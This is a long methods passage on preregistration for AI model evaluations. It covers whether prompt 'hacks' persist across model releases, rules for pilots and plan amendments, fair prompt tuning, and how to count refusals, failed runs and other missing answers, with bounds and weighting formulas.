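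Thomas and colleagues ran 20 models with 11 configurations of prompt and settings. Some prompts were slanted towards the false conclusion, for instance by describing the second day as a follow-up when people might have made healthier substitutions. A configuration counted as a successful "hack" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or called the second day lower in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

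They then checked whether each hack also worked on the next model released. Write H(m, c) = 1 if configuration c hacks model m, and H(m, c) = 0 if it does not. Let next(m, c) be the next model that gives valid results with that configuration. Then:

mitigation rate = (number of pairs with H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0) / (number of pairs with H(m, c) = 1 and a next model)

The rate was 17 of 23 on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%). Seven configurations had hacked GPT-5.4, the last model before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20 in the registered test. The wait for an eligible model is also short. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5.

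### How many hacks would have failed anyway

The threshold for the diaries is very low. A model that chose by tossing a fair coin would pick the second day in at least 53 of the 100 pairs about 31% of the time. A harmless configuration would therefore often count as a hack, and it would then fail to reach the threshold on the next model about 69% of the time. The observed failure rate of 72.7% has a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 84%, so it is consistent with coin tosses.

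The full set of results shows the same pattern. Of the 184 valid diary results, 44 reached 53% and the other 76% fell short. Among the results that came right after a hack, 73% fell short, so knowing that a configuration had hacked one model barely helped predict what it would do to the next.

Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold deliberately, to catch shifts of about three points, and they tested others. They found that mitigation stays high unless the threshold is very small, and took this as a sign of robustness. But luck also becomes less likely to repeat as the threshold rises. A recount of their published diary results gives the following:

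| Threshold | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 44 | 32 (73%) | 69% |
| 55% | 19 | 16 (84%) | 82% |
| 57% | 7 | 7 (100%) | 90% |
| 59% | 2 | 2 (100%) | 96% |

A one-sided test on 100 items becomes significant at the 5% level at 59%. Only two results reached 59%, whereas 184 independent sets of coin tosses would produce about eight. This is probably because every model judged the same pairs, and the second day was lower in 49 of them, so any model that estimates calories fairly well should get a result near 49%. Both results came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the higher one, 62.9%, must be 39 out of 62, with the other 38 answers missing. The configurations hardly biased this task, and there was little real hacking for the protocol to stop.

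The protocol can still be useful, because much of p-hacking is exploiting luck. If the best of eleven configurations won by luck, a single registered run on a new model returns the false positive risk to roughly the test's nominal rate. This follows from the design alone. The experiment was needed to find out whether a prompt that really biases one model will also bias the next, and the diaries don't provide enough evidence to answer that.

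The reviews are slightly more informative because a competent model should label none of them as AI-written, so reaching 3% is less a matter of chance. Of 197 valid results, 23 (12%) reached it. After a hack, the next model reached it in 6 of 23 cases (26%). These numbers are small and the configurations overlap, but they suggest that some biases carry over. Four of the six cases involved prompts that presented ten reviews at once. The bias carried over from Gemini 3 Flash to Claude Opus 4.6, which labelled 3% of reviews as AI-written with two of these prompts, and then to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labelled 13% and 11% with the same two. A researcher who had registered either prompt while Opus 4.6 was the latest model would have got a larger false finding from Sonnet 4.6.

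The registered result of six out of seven adds little. Six of the seven hacks came from the diaries, and at least five of those six would fail about 40% of the time with coin tosses. The result also depends on which model counts as "previous". GPT-5.4 had come out shortly before the registration and was not on the registration's list of pilot models. Starting from GPT-5.3 instead gives five failures out of five.

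Thomas and colleagues also tried to defeat their own protocol. When they assumed that a researcher would register the configuration with the highest score on the latest model, or the one that had hacked the most models so far, mitigation stayed at 60% or above. When they considered one provider's models at a time, it stayed at 50% or above, though on very few cases. They also resampled the diaries to create real effects of known size, and found that tests on the next model detected these effects about as often as a second measurement on the same model did. The protocol therefore seems to cause few additional missed discoveries, at least on this task.

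A researcher might register many configurations in private and reveal only the one that worked. With eleven independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Hashes don't prevent this, since anyone can publish eleven hashes and later release only one file. Registries offer more protection, according to Thomas and colleagues, because AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo. Early access is harder to police, because companies let some outsiders test models before release, and those people may already have access to the "next" model.

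The protocol also doesn't help with questions about a particular model. A researcher can't use a result from some future Model G to learn whether A beats B. Nor can a company use it to choose between two existing products, or a regulator to decide whether a specific system is safe to release. New or hidden items are better protection in these cases.

Such studies could still use the protocol to choose the judge, since the judge is not what they are studying. The researcher could register the judging prompt and have the first eligible model released afterwards grade the answers of A and B. This would prevent anyone from trying several judges and keeping the one that preferred A's style, but it would not remove a bias that most judges share.

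### The debate over whether to register

Language researchers mostly work with data that already exist, as Gelman and Loken do. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) therefore draws on a debate in epidemiology, which also relies on analysing data, rather than on clinical trials. Investigators register a trial before the patients' outcomes occur, but a popular benchmark may have been public for years, and the researcher has probably used it before. This prior exposure is a serious objection to registering an analysis of old data and calling it confirmatory, but a much weaker objection to registering a study whose items or models are new.

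Meta-analysts, who combine the results of published studies, have the same difficulty. They can read all the studies before they register, and a second analysis takes them almost no effort. Vaccaro notes that their register, PROSPERO, still has wide support because meta-analysts have so much freedom over which studies and outcomes to include. This support shows that people in a similar position find registration worthwhile, but not that it has made their conclusions more accurate.

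Another complaint is that any one specification is arbitrary, because thousands of other prompts would have been just as reasonable for deciding whether A is better than B. Vaccaro accepts this limitation and suggests registering a set of specifications, along with a rule for combining them, such as taking the average or the worst case. This is probably the best use of cheap runs. In the invented study, using three registered prompts would triple the cost but keep it low, and readers would not be misled by a lead that appeared with only one of them. Thomas and colleagues distrust robustness checks because researchers can choose which ones to report, but a registered list removes that choice.

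Some critics also associate preregistration with significance tests, which many people who evaluate AI models do not use. Vaccaro answers that researchers can instead register a quantity to estimate, an error measure for predictions, or a threshold for a decision. For example, the owner of a leaderboard without p-values could still fix the scoring rule before any scores come in.

Planning a preregistration takes time, and Vaccaro admits that strict adherence may force researchers to report an analysis they have since recognised as inferior. They can report a better one beside it if they disclose and justify the change. Registration also does not improve a poor idea. If a researcher thinks the items test reasoning when they actually test memory, even a perfect registration will not correct the mistake. The best safeguard is either PREP-Eval's opening phase, which requires a team to state its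 purpose before it chooses a method, or an outside reviewer who reads the plan in time to object.

Vaccaro cites research in psychology in which preregistered studies tended to report smaller effects and more null results. This could be because registration curbs selective analysis or because more careful researchers are more likely to register. Since researchers mostly choose for themselves whether to register, these comparisons cannot separate the two explanations.

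Registered reports have the strongest safeguards but are the slowest option. Van Miltenburg and colleagues see the slowness as an advantage, a basis for what they call "slow science", but it can be a serious handicap in studies of commercial models. The four companies in Thomas and colleagues' study released an eligible model about every fifteen days. At that rate, if peer review of a plan takes three months, about six new models will come out before the researcher can begin, and one of the models in the plan may no longer be available.

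## Pilot runs and protocol amendments

Before a researcher pays for the full study, a pilot run can reveal a broken prompt or a program that crashes. It also produces scores, and a researcher who has seen them can tell which version of the plan suits which model. Rules for pilots and amendments therefore have to let researchers repair faults without letting early scores influence the result.

### What a pilot can settle

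Researchers can safely use a pilot to check things unrelated to which model is ahead, such as whether the software can read the replies, how often requests fail, what a run costs and how much the answers vary. Pilots are usually cheap. The pilot and admission checks for *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence, cost $13.80.

A pilot of 50 runs will expose common faults but can miss rare ones. If 2% of requests fail, the chance of seeing no failure in 50 runs is 0.98^50, or 36%. Running 50 items on each of the six models in the invented study gives 300 runs and reduces that chance to 0.2%, provided the fault affects every model. If it affects only Model B, only the 50 runs on that model can reveal it.

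Even one trial run can reveal an error that would ruin a study. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, describe repairs to three of their own registered studies, in which a language model proposed rules and a program checked them. In one, the model had to design a payment scheme for 20 workers with a budget of 50 units. The checker required each worker to be paid at least 3 units, or 60 in all, so no scheme could pass. After a single trial failed, the researchers found the mistake and raised the budget to 100. Otherwise they might have concluded that language models can't design such schemes.

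In another of the studies, a bug let each scoring run alter the data for the next one. It caused no crash, and only the identical scores in a trial revealed it. Chen and colleagues recommend putting the most review effort into silent faults like this one. The advice is sensible, but it is based on three repairs by one team.

Some faults can be found without model scores. Before the first run of *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on Norwegian law, the author had AI agents audit the registered plan. The agents found a wrong answer in the answer key, hypotheses too unclear to test without asking the author what they meant, and answer formats that the scoring program couldn't read.

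Pilots can also show how noisy a study will be. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran four registered studies of a model's "harness", meaning its prompts, length limits and answer-reading code. In the pilot for the fourth, they ran an automatic search for better prompts 12 times. The standard deviation of one measure across searches was 9.8 points for one model and 4.7 for the other. They chose five searches per condition and stated in the plan that even five would not give the precision they wanted.

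Fixing unreadable answers can change scores greatly. Xu and Chen ran Qwen3-14B on a benchmark about ageing, with a limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) for its reasoning and answer together. It gave readable answers to about 0.1% of the questions. With the reasoning stage off and a higher limit, it gave readable answers to 56%, and its accuracy rose from almost zero to 20%. Researchers should choose such a fix by the share of replies it makes readable, without looking at accuracy. The fix will still help Model A most if most of the unreadable replies come from A, but the researchers won't have chosen it for that reason.

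### The best of eight prompts

Using a pilot to choose the prompt, metric, hypothesis or models is riskier, because the pilot's scores can directly influence the choice. Suppose a researcher tries eight prompts on 50 items, and the model's true accuracy is 60% with each. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The best of eight independent scores is on average 1.42 standard errors, or about 10 points, too high, so the chosen prompt will score about 70% in the pilot but about 60% on new items.

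Suppose the researcher keeps those 50 items among the 400 in the main study. If the model repeats its pilot answers, the final score will be too high by about 10 × 50/400, or 1.2 points, which is more than the one-point gap between Models A and B. If the prompts' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the 10 points fall to 7 and the 1.2 points fall to 0.9.

Leaving out the 50 pilot items removes this bias and raises the standard error of the final score only from 2.4 to 2.6 points. *Upgrade the Retriever First* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, piloted on 30 scientific papers and 73 technical questions. The researchers used the results to set the sample sizes and margins, and excluded all of those papers and questions from the confirmatory samples.

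A small pilot can also suggest the wrong hypothesis. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judge models notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. They gave the judges an official record of replacements that left some out. Of the affected errors it had caught without the record, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 1 of 11 in the pilot and 8 of 17 in the main study. If they had registered the hypothesis "Claude resists incomplete records" after the pilot, it would have been wrong. Most of the difference between the two results came from which replacements the record left out.

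Shah and colleagues at first reused pilot replies wherever the prompt was identical, then requested all of them again. For each judge, the new replies changed the scores of at most 12 of 1,152 items, and they did not change any of the conclusions.

Researchers can limit their own discretion by writing down beforehand what would make them abandon a plan. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, the pilot met the stopping conditions in 23 instances, which ended that version of the plan. The researchers then wrote new conditions and checked them on the same pilot data, and none was met. This second check is weak evidence, because anyone can set a threshold that known data will pass. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of AI agents passing work to one another, amended its plan after a pilot and repeated the pilot under the new version before starting the confirmatory run. Passing a repeated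 pilot is stronger evidence than passing a check on old data, because the new pilot could fail.

### How medical trials change a plan

Clinical researchers often amend their protocols. SPIRIT 2025, a checklist of what a trial protocol should contain, lists a version number and date, and a plan to tell the relevant parties about important changes. Readers can compare the date of a change with what the investigators knew at the time, although such a record can't prevent a bad change.

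A protocol change is safest when the people who decide on it have not seen the treatments compared. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the investigators know who is receiving which drug. If the investigators look at all the patients together and find that blood pressure varies more than they expected, they can safely enlarge the trial, because that variation reveals almost nothing about which drug works better.

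In 1990 the statisticians Janet Wittes and Erica Brittain proposed the internal pilot, in which investigators use the variation among the first patients to recalculate the sample size and still count those patients in the final result. They can count those patients because an estimate of variation doesn't favour either treatment. The advice to leave pilot items out still applies when the items were used to tune a prompt, because the chosen prompt happened to score well on them.

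AI researchers can do the same when two models answer the same items. They need the disagreement rate d, which is the share of items that exactly one of the models gets right. If A and B are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either, so the total shows how noisy the comparison is without showing who is winning. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, the study needs roughly this many items:

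n = 7.84 × d / δ²

If the models disagree on 20% of items, the researcher needs about 1,740 items to detect a difference of three points. If they disagree on 10%, about 870 are enough. A script can print the disagreement rate without showing the two scores. In the invented study, 400 items at 20% disagreement would reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, which would be useful to know before spending money to compare models one point apart.

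Sometimes investigators have to see the comparison itself, for example to drop a dose that isn't working. In 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, released E20, a draft guideline on trials that allow this, called adaptive designs. It covers changes that investigators plan beforehand and make after looking at interim results. Investigators have to limit the risk of false conclusions, usually with a statistical method that accounts for the extra looks at the data, and restrict who sees the interim results.

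The statistical allowance is needed because each extra look at the data increases the chance of a false positive, as the simulation by Simmons and colleagues showed. An investigator who plans two equally spaced looks can use a significance threshold of about 2.9% at each and keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

In AI evaluations, whoever runs the code can usually print the scores at any time, so blinding takes deliberate effort. Some researchers instead record what they had seen before amending a plan. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a flaw in its measurements on earlier test sets and amended the plan for a new one. According to its record, the researchers had looked only at build statistics and job progress, and at none of the new answers or scores. They added a corrected scoring method and kept every original metric. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) drafted an amendment from outside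 reviews of its registration text. It disclosed that the researchers had seen summary figures from a 30-essay pilot but had computed nothing on the main data. Readers have to take such statements on trust, as they do the attestation in Vaccaro's template.

### Three amended studies

Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, changed their primary outcome after seeing half of their data. They were testing whether language models recommend a cancer drug when the tumour has a mutation that makes it resistant to that drug. They had split the cases by gene into an exploratory half and a confirmatory half. The original outcome counted any endorsement of the drug, including "consider". While analysing the exploratory half, they realised that a doctor might sometimes reasonably consider such a drug, so they narrowed the outcome to unqualified strong recommendations. They filed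 the amendment on the same day as the original plan, before using the confirmatory half.

In Gelman and Loken's notation, splitting the sample turns the improvised test T(y; φ(y)) into T(y₂; φ(y₁)). The analysis choices, φ, then depend only on the exploratory half, y₁, and luck in that half can't carry over into y₂ as long as the two halves are independent. Keeping all of a gene's cases in the same half helps with independence, because a model that misunderstands a gene will probably get several of its cases wrong.

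The new outcome made the results look weaker. In the confirmatory half, strong recommendations were significantly rarer for resistant tumours than for responsive ones in 3 of 9 models. On the original outcome, which Ashrafi and Daneshjou still reported, the difference was significant in 5 of 9. They describe the registered result as "null-to-weak" and attribute it to low statistical power, since the confirmatory half covered only 14 genes. After seeing this result, they devised another measure, which became the paper's main one, and they correctly labelled everything based on it exploratory.

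Splitting the invented study in the same way would leave 200 items for the confirmatory test and raise the standard error of a score near 78% from 2.1 to 2.9 points. Researchers who can write new items can avoid this loss of precision.

Shah and colleagues made their most important amendment before any model had seen a test item, but it was harder to justify. Besides their main study, which used internet standards, they ran a case study on Indian rooftop-solar rules with an answer key that an AI system had helped to write. Their plan required human checkers to accept 95% of the answers in the key and to agree with the automatic scorer 95% of the time. The checkers accepted 57% and agreed with the scorer 70% of the time. The researchers then dropped both requirements and promised to report the figures instead. They also relaxed a rule about disputed cases, which let them keep 42 of 60 cases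 instead of 6.

The researchers made this amendment before any results existed, so they couldn't have made it to rescue a result they liked. But a quality gate is meant to stop a study with unreliable answers, and amending the plan early doesn't make the answers more reliable. One model, Gemma, had two significant results, each with an adjusted p-value of .043. When the researchers removed the cases with answers known to be flawed, both p-values rose to .083. They were right to put the case study in an appendix, describe it as purely descriptive and base none of their main conclusions on it.

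Dropping a criterion does less harm if readers can still see whether the study would have met it. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested whether longer reasoning makes models worse at highly uncertain questions. Before collecting data, Bogdan dropped one condition for success but still planned to report the figure it was based on.

Xu and Chen had a much stricter rule for their studies involving a model trained on ageing research. After registration, they could make a change only if it didn't alter the requests, how answers were read, the scoring or the order of calls. They also had to write a note and reproduce the recorded request hashes in a dry run. Any other change required a new registration.

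This rule is easy to check, but it misses some important changes. In Xu and Chen's third study, automatic checks halted several searches for better prompts, so they amended the checks to let the searches continue. The requests and scoring stayed the same, but Xu and Chen acknowledge that nobody knows which prompts the original code would have selected. They made the changes before any test call, so the test results could not have influenced the amendments.

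In their fourth study, the researchers had promised to commit a list of request hashes before a certain stage but did not do so. After the results were in, the AI agent Codex pointed out in a review that this was a deviation, and that under their own rules any deviation made every claim descriptive. They relabelled the whole study as descriptive, although all 8,426 numbers in the report stayed the same. The penalty seems disproportionate, because the missing list had not affected any of the answers.

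A better test is whether a change could have affected the result. Chen and colleagues applied this test when a program crashed after completing 37 pairs of practice and test problems. The program was supposed to replace any unsolvable problem but replaced only unsolvable practice problems. They fixed the program, kept the 37 pairs, and published a check that anyone can rerun to confirm that all 37 test problems were solvable.

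They also stress that none of their repairs altered a registered criterion or threshold, which is less reassuring. In the payment study, they changed the simulated market so that workers could refuse bad terms, because otherwise schemes that broke the rules would have won automatically. The criterion kept its wording but now applied to a different market. An unclear rule can also change a result without any amendment. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), the researchers chose one of two readings of a registered sentence about error margins, which raised the number of published claims below a planning threshold from 1 to 5 out of 12. They later decided that their reading was wrong.

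### Tuning prompts on purpose

Evaluators who want to know what a model can do at its best have to tune its prompts, a practice called elicitation. This seems incompatible with registering one prompt and sticking to it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science partly resolves the conflict by advising evaluators to score every model's replies in the same way, but to decide how far to standardise the prompts based on what they want to learn.

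An elicitation plan can register the tuning procedure instead of the final prompt. It would state which settings the evaluator may change, how many versions each model gets, which items to tune on and how to choose the final version. In its 2026 guidance, the Network asks evaluators to document each iteration, including what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It also warns that tuning on the items used for the reported score is among the most common and serious mistakes.

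Choosing between versions of a system on a small set of items can greatly inflate its score. Xu and Chen cite a 2026 study by Hu and Tang of programs that repeatedly change a system and keep whichever version scores better. When the programs compared versions on 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items. The gap was far smaller with 256 items.

Held-out items, which the researcher never uses for tuning, remove this inflation, but the comparison is still unfair if one model received more tuning than the other. Suppose the true accuracies of the eight prompts from the earlier example have a standard deviation of three points. On 50 tuning items, the highest-scoring prompt will score almost 11 points above average, and about 1.7 points of that will be real. If the researcher tunes only A and gives B an average prompt, A will keep that 1.7-point advantage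 on the held-out items even if the models are equally good. With 400 tuning items, the researcher would identify good prompts more reliably, and A's advantage would grow to about 3.3 points.

Real tuning can matter even more. In their third study, Xu and Chen used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the ones that score better. On a financial news sentiment test, the tuned prompts beat the untuned setting by 12 to 17 points on items not used in the search. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, they changed accuracy by at most two points. Comparing a tuned model with an untuned one could therefore be almost fair on one benchmark and badly misleading on another.

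The obvious remedy is to give every model the same number of attempts on the same tuning items. Some models will still gain more than others, which is acceptable if the aim is to measure how well each performs after a given amount of tuning. Chen and colleagues used equal budgets for a different purpose. They paired each language model with a program that proposed rules at random and received the same number of evaluations, which shows how much a search achieves just by trying many rules.

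Tuning can also produce a gain that holds on new items but only matches a simple baseline. On the ageing benchmark, GEPA raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 20% to about 54%, but a baseline that always gave the most common answer also scored 54%. On the part that asked whether a person would survive ten years, the model with tuned prompts answered "yes" at least 94% of the time. Comparing tuned and untuned prompts on held-out items would have shown only the improvement, so an elicitation plan should also register a simple baseline like this one.

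### How to classify a change

Whenever researchers want to change a registered plan, they can start by writing down what anyone on the team has already seen, and on which items. Next they list everything that the change affects, including stopping rules and new readings of unclear sentences. They then ask whether what they had seen could have told them which choice would favour a model or a hypothesis. The answers lead to one of these outcomes:

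| What the team has seen | What changes | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|
| No replies, or only costs and figures pooled across models | Any part of the plan, before the main run | Confirmatory |
| Pilot scores on separate items | Prompt, metric, hypothesis or models | Confirmatory on the main items, with the pilot items left out |
| Errors in the main run, but no scores | A repair that treats all models alike and leaves finished runs valid | Confirmatory, with a check that readers can rerun |
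| Scores on some of the main items | Any choice that could favour a model or hypothesis | Confirmatory only on unseen or new items |
| Scores on all the main items | Any choice that could favour a model or hypothesis | Exploratory until a test on new items, with the original analysis beside it |

If a repair invalidates the finished runs, the researcher has to discard them and rerun every model. "New items" has to mean new questions, not new runs on the old ones. A change that keeps its confirmatory status can still be a bad one, as the abandoned quality gates show.

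Some additions to a protocol fall between confirmatory and exploratory. In *Upgrade the Retriever First*, the researchers planned extra tests after seeing their main results, but published each plan before building or scoring the systems it covered. They reported most of this work separately as "pre-specified secondary", so readers can see that the tests were planned in advance, but after the main results were known.

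In the invented study, A won the pilot with one prompt and B with the other. The pilot items were separate, so luck on them can't inflate the final score. But one prompt may suit A better, and a researcher who hopes A will win would be tempted to choose it. Tossing a coin would prevent the researcher from influencing the choice. Registering both prompts and averaging the scores, as Vaccaro suggests for arbitrary choices, would be even better.

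## Missing responses and failed runs

Some runs end without a scorable answer. The researcher can count such a run as wrong, exclude it or rerun it, and this choice can change which model scores highest. The right choice depends on why the answer is missing and what the study is meant to measure.

### Why a run has no answer

A transport failure occurs when the request or the reply gets lost, for example through a network error or an overloaded server. It usually provides no evidence about the model. In a provider refusal, the company's systems reject the request before it reaches the model, because a content filter blocks it or it is too large. In a model refusal, the model declines to answer. Unreadable output is a reply from which the scoring program can't extract an answer. A run exhausts its budget when the reply reaches its length limit or an AI agent uses up the actions it is allowed.

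Refusals and malformed output can end up as the same blank in a results file. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) counted them separately in *JudgeSense*, which tested whether 25 judge models give the same verdict when the instruction is reworded. On a task that involved picking which of two passages better answered a query, Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the time and gave malformed output another 22.4%. A combined failure rate of 47% would have been much less useful, because a clearer instruction about format might fix the malformed replies but probably not the refusals. The passages came from a collection of COVID-19 research, so a biology safeguard may have caused the refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the time on the same task, and the other judges hardly ever refused.

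A study can also run out of budget before it finishes. On another task, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran out of API credit after 44 of Sonnet's 260 comparisons and 170 of Opus's. They reported no sensitivity estimate for either because both fell below a minimum sample size, which they disclose they added after seeing the first judge's results.

Some failures are hard to categorize. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, models estimated probabilities from six short, abstract reports. A content filter rejected nine of these prompts before GPT-6-Luna could answer them. The researchers treated the rejections as refusals and recorded this as a deviation from their plan. A plan that listed provider refusals separately would have established in advance how to classify them.

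### Three types of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a blank depends on.

Answers are missing completely at random if the chance that an answer is missing doesn't depend on the item or the answer. Suppose a brief network fault loses 40 of 400 requests that the researcher sent in random order. The remaining 360 items are a random sample of the full set, so the score is slightly less precise but not biased. If the researcher had sorted the items by difficulty, the same fault could have removed the 40 hardest.

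Answers are called "missing at random" if the chance that an answer is missing depends only on things the researcher has recorded. For example, requests with long documents may time out more often. The researcher can correct for document length if, among documents of the same length, timeouts are equally common whether or not the model would have answered correctly.

Answers are missing not at random if the chance of a blank depends on the missing answer itself, even after the researcher accounts for all the recorded data. A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low, or that reasons about problems it can't solve until it hits its length limit, will mostly leave blank the items it would have got wrong. Excluding these items from the score makes the model look better than it is.

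Recorded data can show that responses are not missing completely at random, but no test on recorded data can distinguish "missing at random" from "missing not at random", because that would require the missing answers. Wang (2026) tested whether missing responses in *MIRROR*, a benchmark of whether models know their own limits, were linked to the model, subject, difficulty or response length, and concluded that they were not missing completely at random.

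AI researchers can sometimes recover missing answers, which is rarely possible in a survey of people. If 40 replies hit the length limit, the researcher can rerun those items with a higher limit and count how many answers are correct. Unless the preregistered plan called for the reruns, the extra answers belong in a separate analysis.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose Models A and B attempt the same 400 items. A answers all of them and gets 240 right, or 60.0%. B refuses 40 and gets 230 of the other 360 right. Leaving out the refusals gives B a score of 230/360, or 63.9%, which is higher than A's, but counting them as failures gives B 230/400, or 57.5%, which is lower.

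B's score on all 400 items, had it answered them, must lie between 57.5% (if it would have got all 40 wrong) and 67.5% (if it would have got all 40 right). In general, if a model gets c of n items right and m are missing:

c/n ≤ full score ≤ (c + m)/n

For ratings on a scale from L to U, let ȳ be the average of the ratings the researcher has and q the share that is missing:

(1 − q)ȳ + qL ≤ full average ≤ (1 − q)ȳ + qU

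These bounds hold regardless of why answers are missing, but they don't include sampling error, which the researcher has to add. Their width is q(U − L), so halving q, the share of missing answers, halves the uncertainty due to missing answers.

If the bounds don't show which model is better, the researcher can calculate what it would take to change the order. B would tie with A if it got 10 of the 40 refused items right. That is 25%, compared with 63.9% on the items it answered. On multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing would get about 10 right. So B is probably the more capable model, unless it refused mainly the questions it would have got wrong. A is still the better choice for someone who needs an answer to every question.

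Bounds can also show that a precise-looking score is very uncertain. In Thomas and colleagues' food diary task, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 62.9% excluded 38 missing answers out of 100. With those included, the score could be anywhere from 39% to 77%.

### Weighting the remaining answers

Inverse-probability weighting gives a single estimate instead of a range. The researcher estimates the chance that each kind of item gets an answer, then divides each score by that chance. If Rᵢ is 1 when item i has an answer and 0 when it doesn't, Yᵢ is its score and pᵢ is its chance of having an answer, then:

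weighted score = (1/n) × Σ RᵢYᵢ / pᵢ

Suppose 80 of the 400 items are medical, and B refuses 40 of them but answers everything else. It gets 20 of the other 40 medical items right, and 210 of the 320 non-medical items. Because B answered only half the medical items, each one it answered counts twice, so the weighted score is (210 + 2 × 20)/400, or 62.5%. That is lower than the 63.9% B gets when refusals are left out, because leaving them out gives too little weight to medical items, which are harder for B.

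The method assumes that B would do as well on the medical items it refused as on those it answered. If B instead refused only items it would have got wrong, its full score would be 57.5% and the weighted estimate would be five points too high. The method also becomes unreliable when a model answers very few items of some kind. If B had answered only two medical items, each would count as 40, and one lucky guess would add ten points to the estimate.

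Weighting fails if a model can't answer a certain kind of item at all. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, gave ten models the records of patients at a large public hospital in South Africa, including scans, laboratory results and doctors' notes. The two Claude models accepted at most 100 images per request, and some patients had several hundred. The researchers had already cut long scans to 90 frames, partly to stay under this cap, but the Claude models still gave diagnoses for only about 65% of cases, compared with about 96% for the OpenAI and xAI models and more than 99% for Google's.

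The researchers know how many images each case had, but weighting by image count would not solve the problem, because the chance of a Claude diagnosis is zero for a case with 300 images and there are no Claude diagnoses of similar cases to give extra weight to. Worst-case bounds are too wide to help much. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, so with 35% missing the bounds are 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 points apart, whereas the best model's lead on each measure was at most 0.12 points. Comparing all ten models on the cases they all diagnosed would be fair, but the results would apply only to patients with few images.

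### Intention-to-treat analysis

In an intention-to-treat analysis, clinical researchers compare everyone assigned to a drug with everyone assigned to the alternative, including patients who stopped their assigned treatment or never started it. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the outset, and analysing only the patients who followed instructions can undo this.

The Coronary Drug Project, a large American heart trial, produced a famous example in 1980. Among men assigned to the cholesterol drug clofibrate, about 15% of those who took most of their capsules died within five years, compared with 25% of those who took fewer. The placebo group showed a similar gap, with 15% and 28%, so men who took their capsules regularly evidently differed from the others in ways that had nothing to do with the drug.

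Evaluation studies can keep every planned item in the analysis. The items a model answers may not represent the full set, just as the patients who took their capsules did not represent all the patients in the trial. If each model leaves out different items, the models' scores are no longer based on the same test.

The principle doesn't determine what score to give a missing answer. Investigators can often find out whether a patient who stopped taking a drug is still alive, but when a model refuses a question, there is no answer to look up. Counting the refusal as wrong is a separate decision, much like the common rule in smoking-cessation trials that anyone who drops out of contact counts as a smoker. Trials also have no equivalent of harmlessly resending a lost request a minute later, because nobody can repeat a patient's last five years.

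### What users receive or what the model can do

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, including how it counts disruptions such as refusals. Most disputes about missing answers are about the estimand. A study of what users receive should count a refusal as a failure, because the user got no help. If the study is about what a model can do, researchers usually have to estimate how the model would have performed without the disruption, or give a range.

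| Event | What users receive | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Transport failure | Retry as often as the real product does, then count as a failure | Retry up to a fixed limit, then treat as missing and give bounds |
| Provider refusal | Count as a failure | Treat as missing and give bounds |
| Model refusal | Count as a failure, unless refusing is the right response | Report the rate separately and give bounds |
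| Unreadable output | Count as a failure if a user couldn't read it either | Repair the scoring program and rescore every model |
| Exhausted budget | Count as a failure at the product's normal limit | Count as a failure at a generous limit fixed beforehand |

Bassett and colleagues scored only the diagnoses they received. They explain that companies set the image limits and will probably relax them within two years, and that the share of missing diagnoses depends on how many scans the particular patients had. They estimate that penalising missing diagnoses would have cut the Claude models' scores by about a third. The ten models' average scores differed by less than 15%, so the penalty would have put both Claude models in the bottom two places.

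Their reasons make sense if the aim is to compare diagnostic skill. But they set out to measure real-world performance, and a hospital using either Claude model in October 2025 would have had no diagnosis for about a third of these patients. They did publish the response rates beside the scores, so a hospital can adjust the scores itself.

Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *The LALA Benchmark* and scored every blank as zero. They asked 17 models 236 questions about language and literature, then asked most of the questions again in several wordings. In the repeat, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning failed to produce a readable answer to 757 of 2,131 prompts (35.5%). With those failures scored as zero, it got 19.3%, compared with 27.9% for Ministral 3 14B Instruct. When Foster and colleagues left out the failures, along with 23 questions on which every attempt had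 failed, Reasoning led by 29.8% to 28.3%.

The failed records contained token IDs instead of readable text, so a software fault may have caused the failures, which would be a reason to exclude them. But neither model had any missing responses in the original run, where human markers put Instruct ahead by 34.9% to 29.7%. Reasoning's small lead in the repeat may exist only because the failures removed prompts on which it would have done badly. This comparison isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.6 Sol, not human markers, scored the repeat.

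The treatment of missing responses did not affect first place in the same ranking. Claude Fable 5 came first in the repeat with 62.0%, even with its 47 failures scored as zero. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 56.0% and had no failures, so scoring Fable's failures any other way could only have increased its lead.

Wang reported the main result under several rules. In one experiment, Wang gave 16 models two-part tasks and measured how often they answered incorrectly on their own in a subject they were weak in. Handing the question to a tool or a person did not count as a failure. Wang then compared the models' normal behaviour with a condition in which outside software forced them to hand over questions in their weak subjects. API failures removed 28% of the responses in this experiment.

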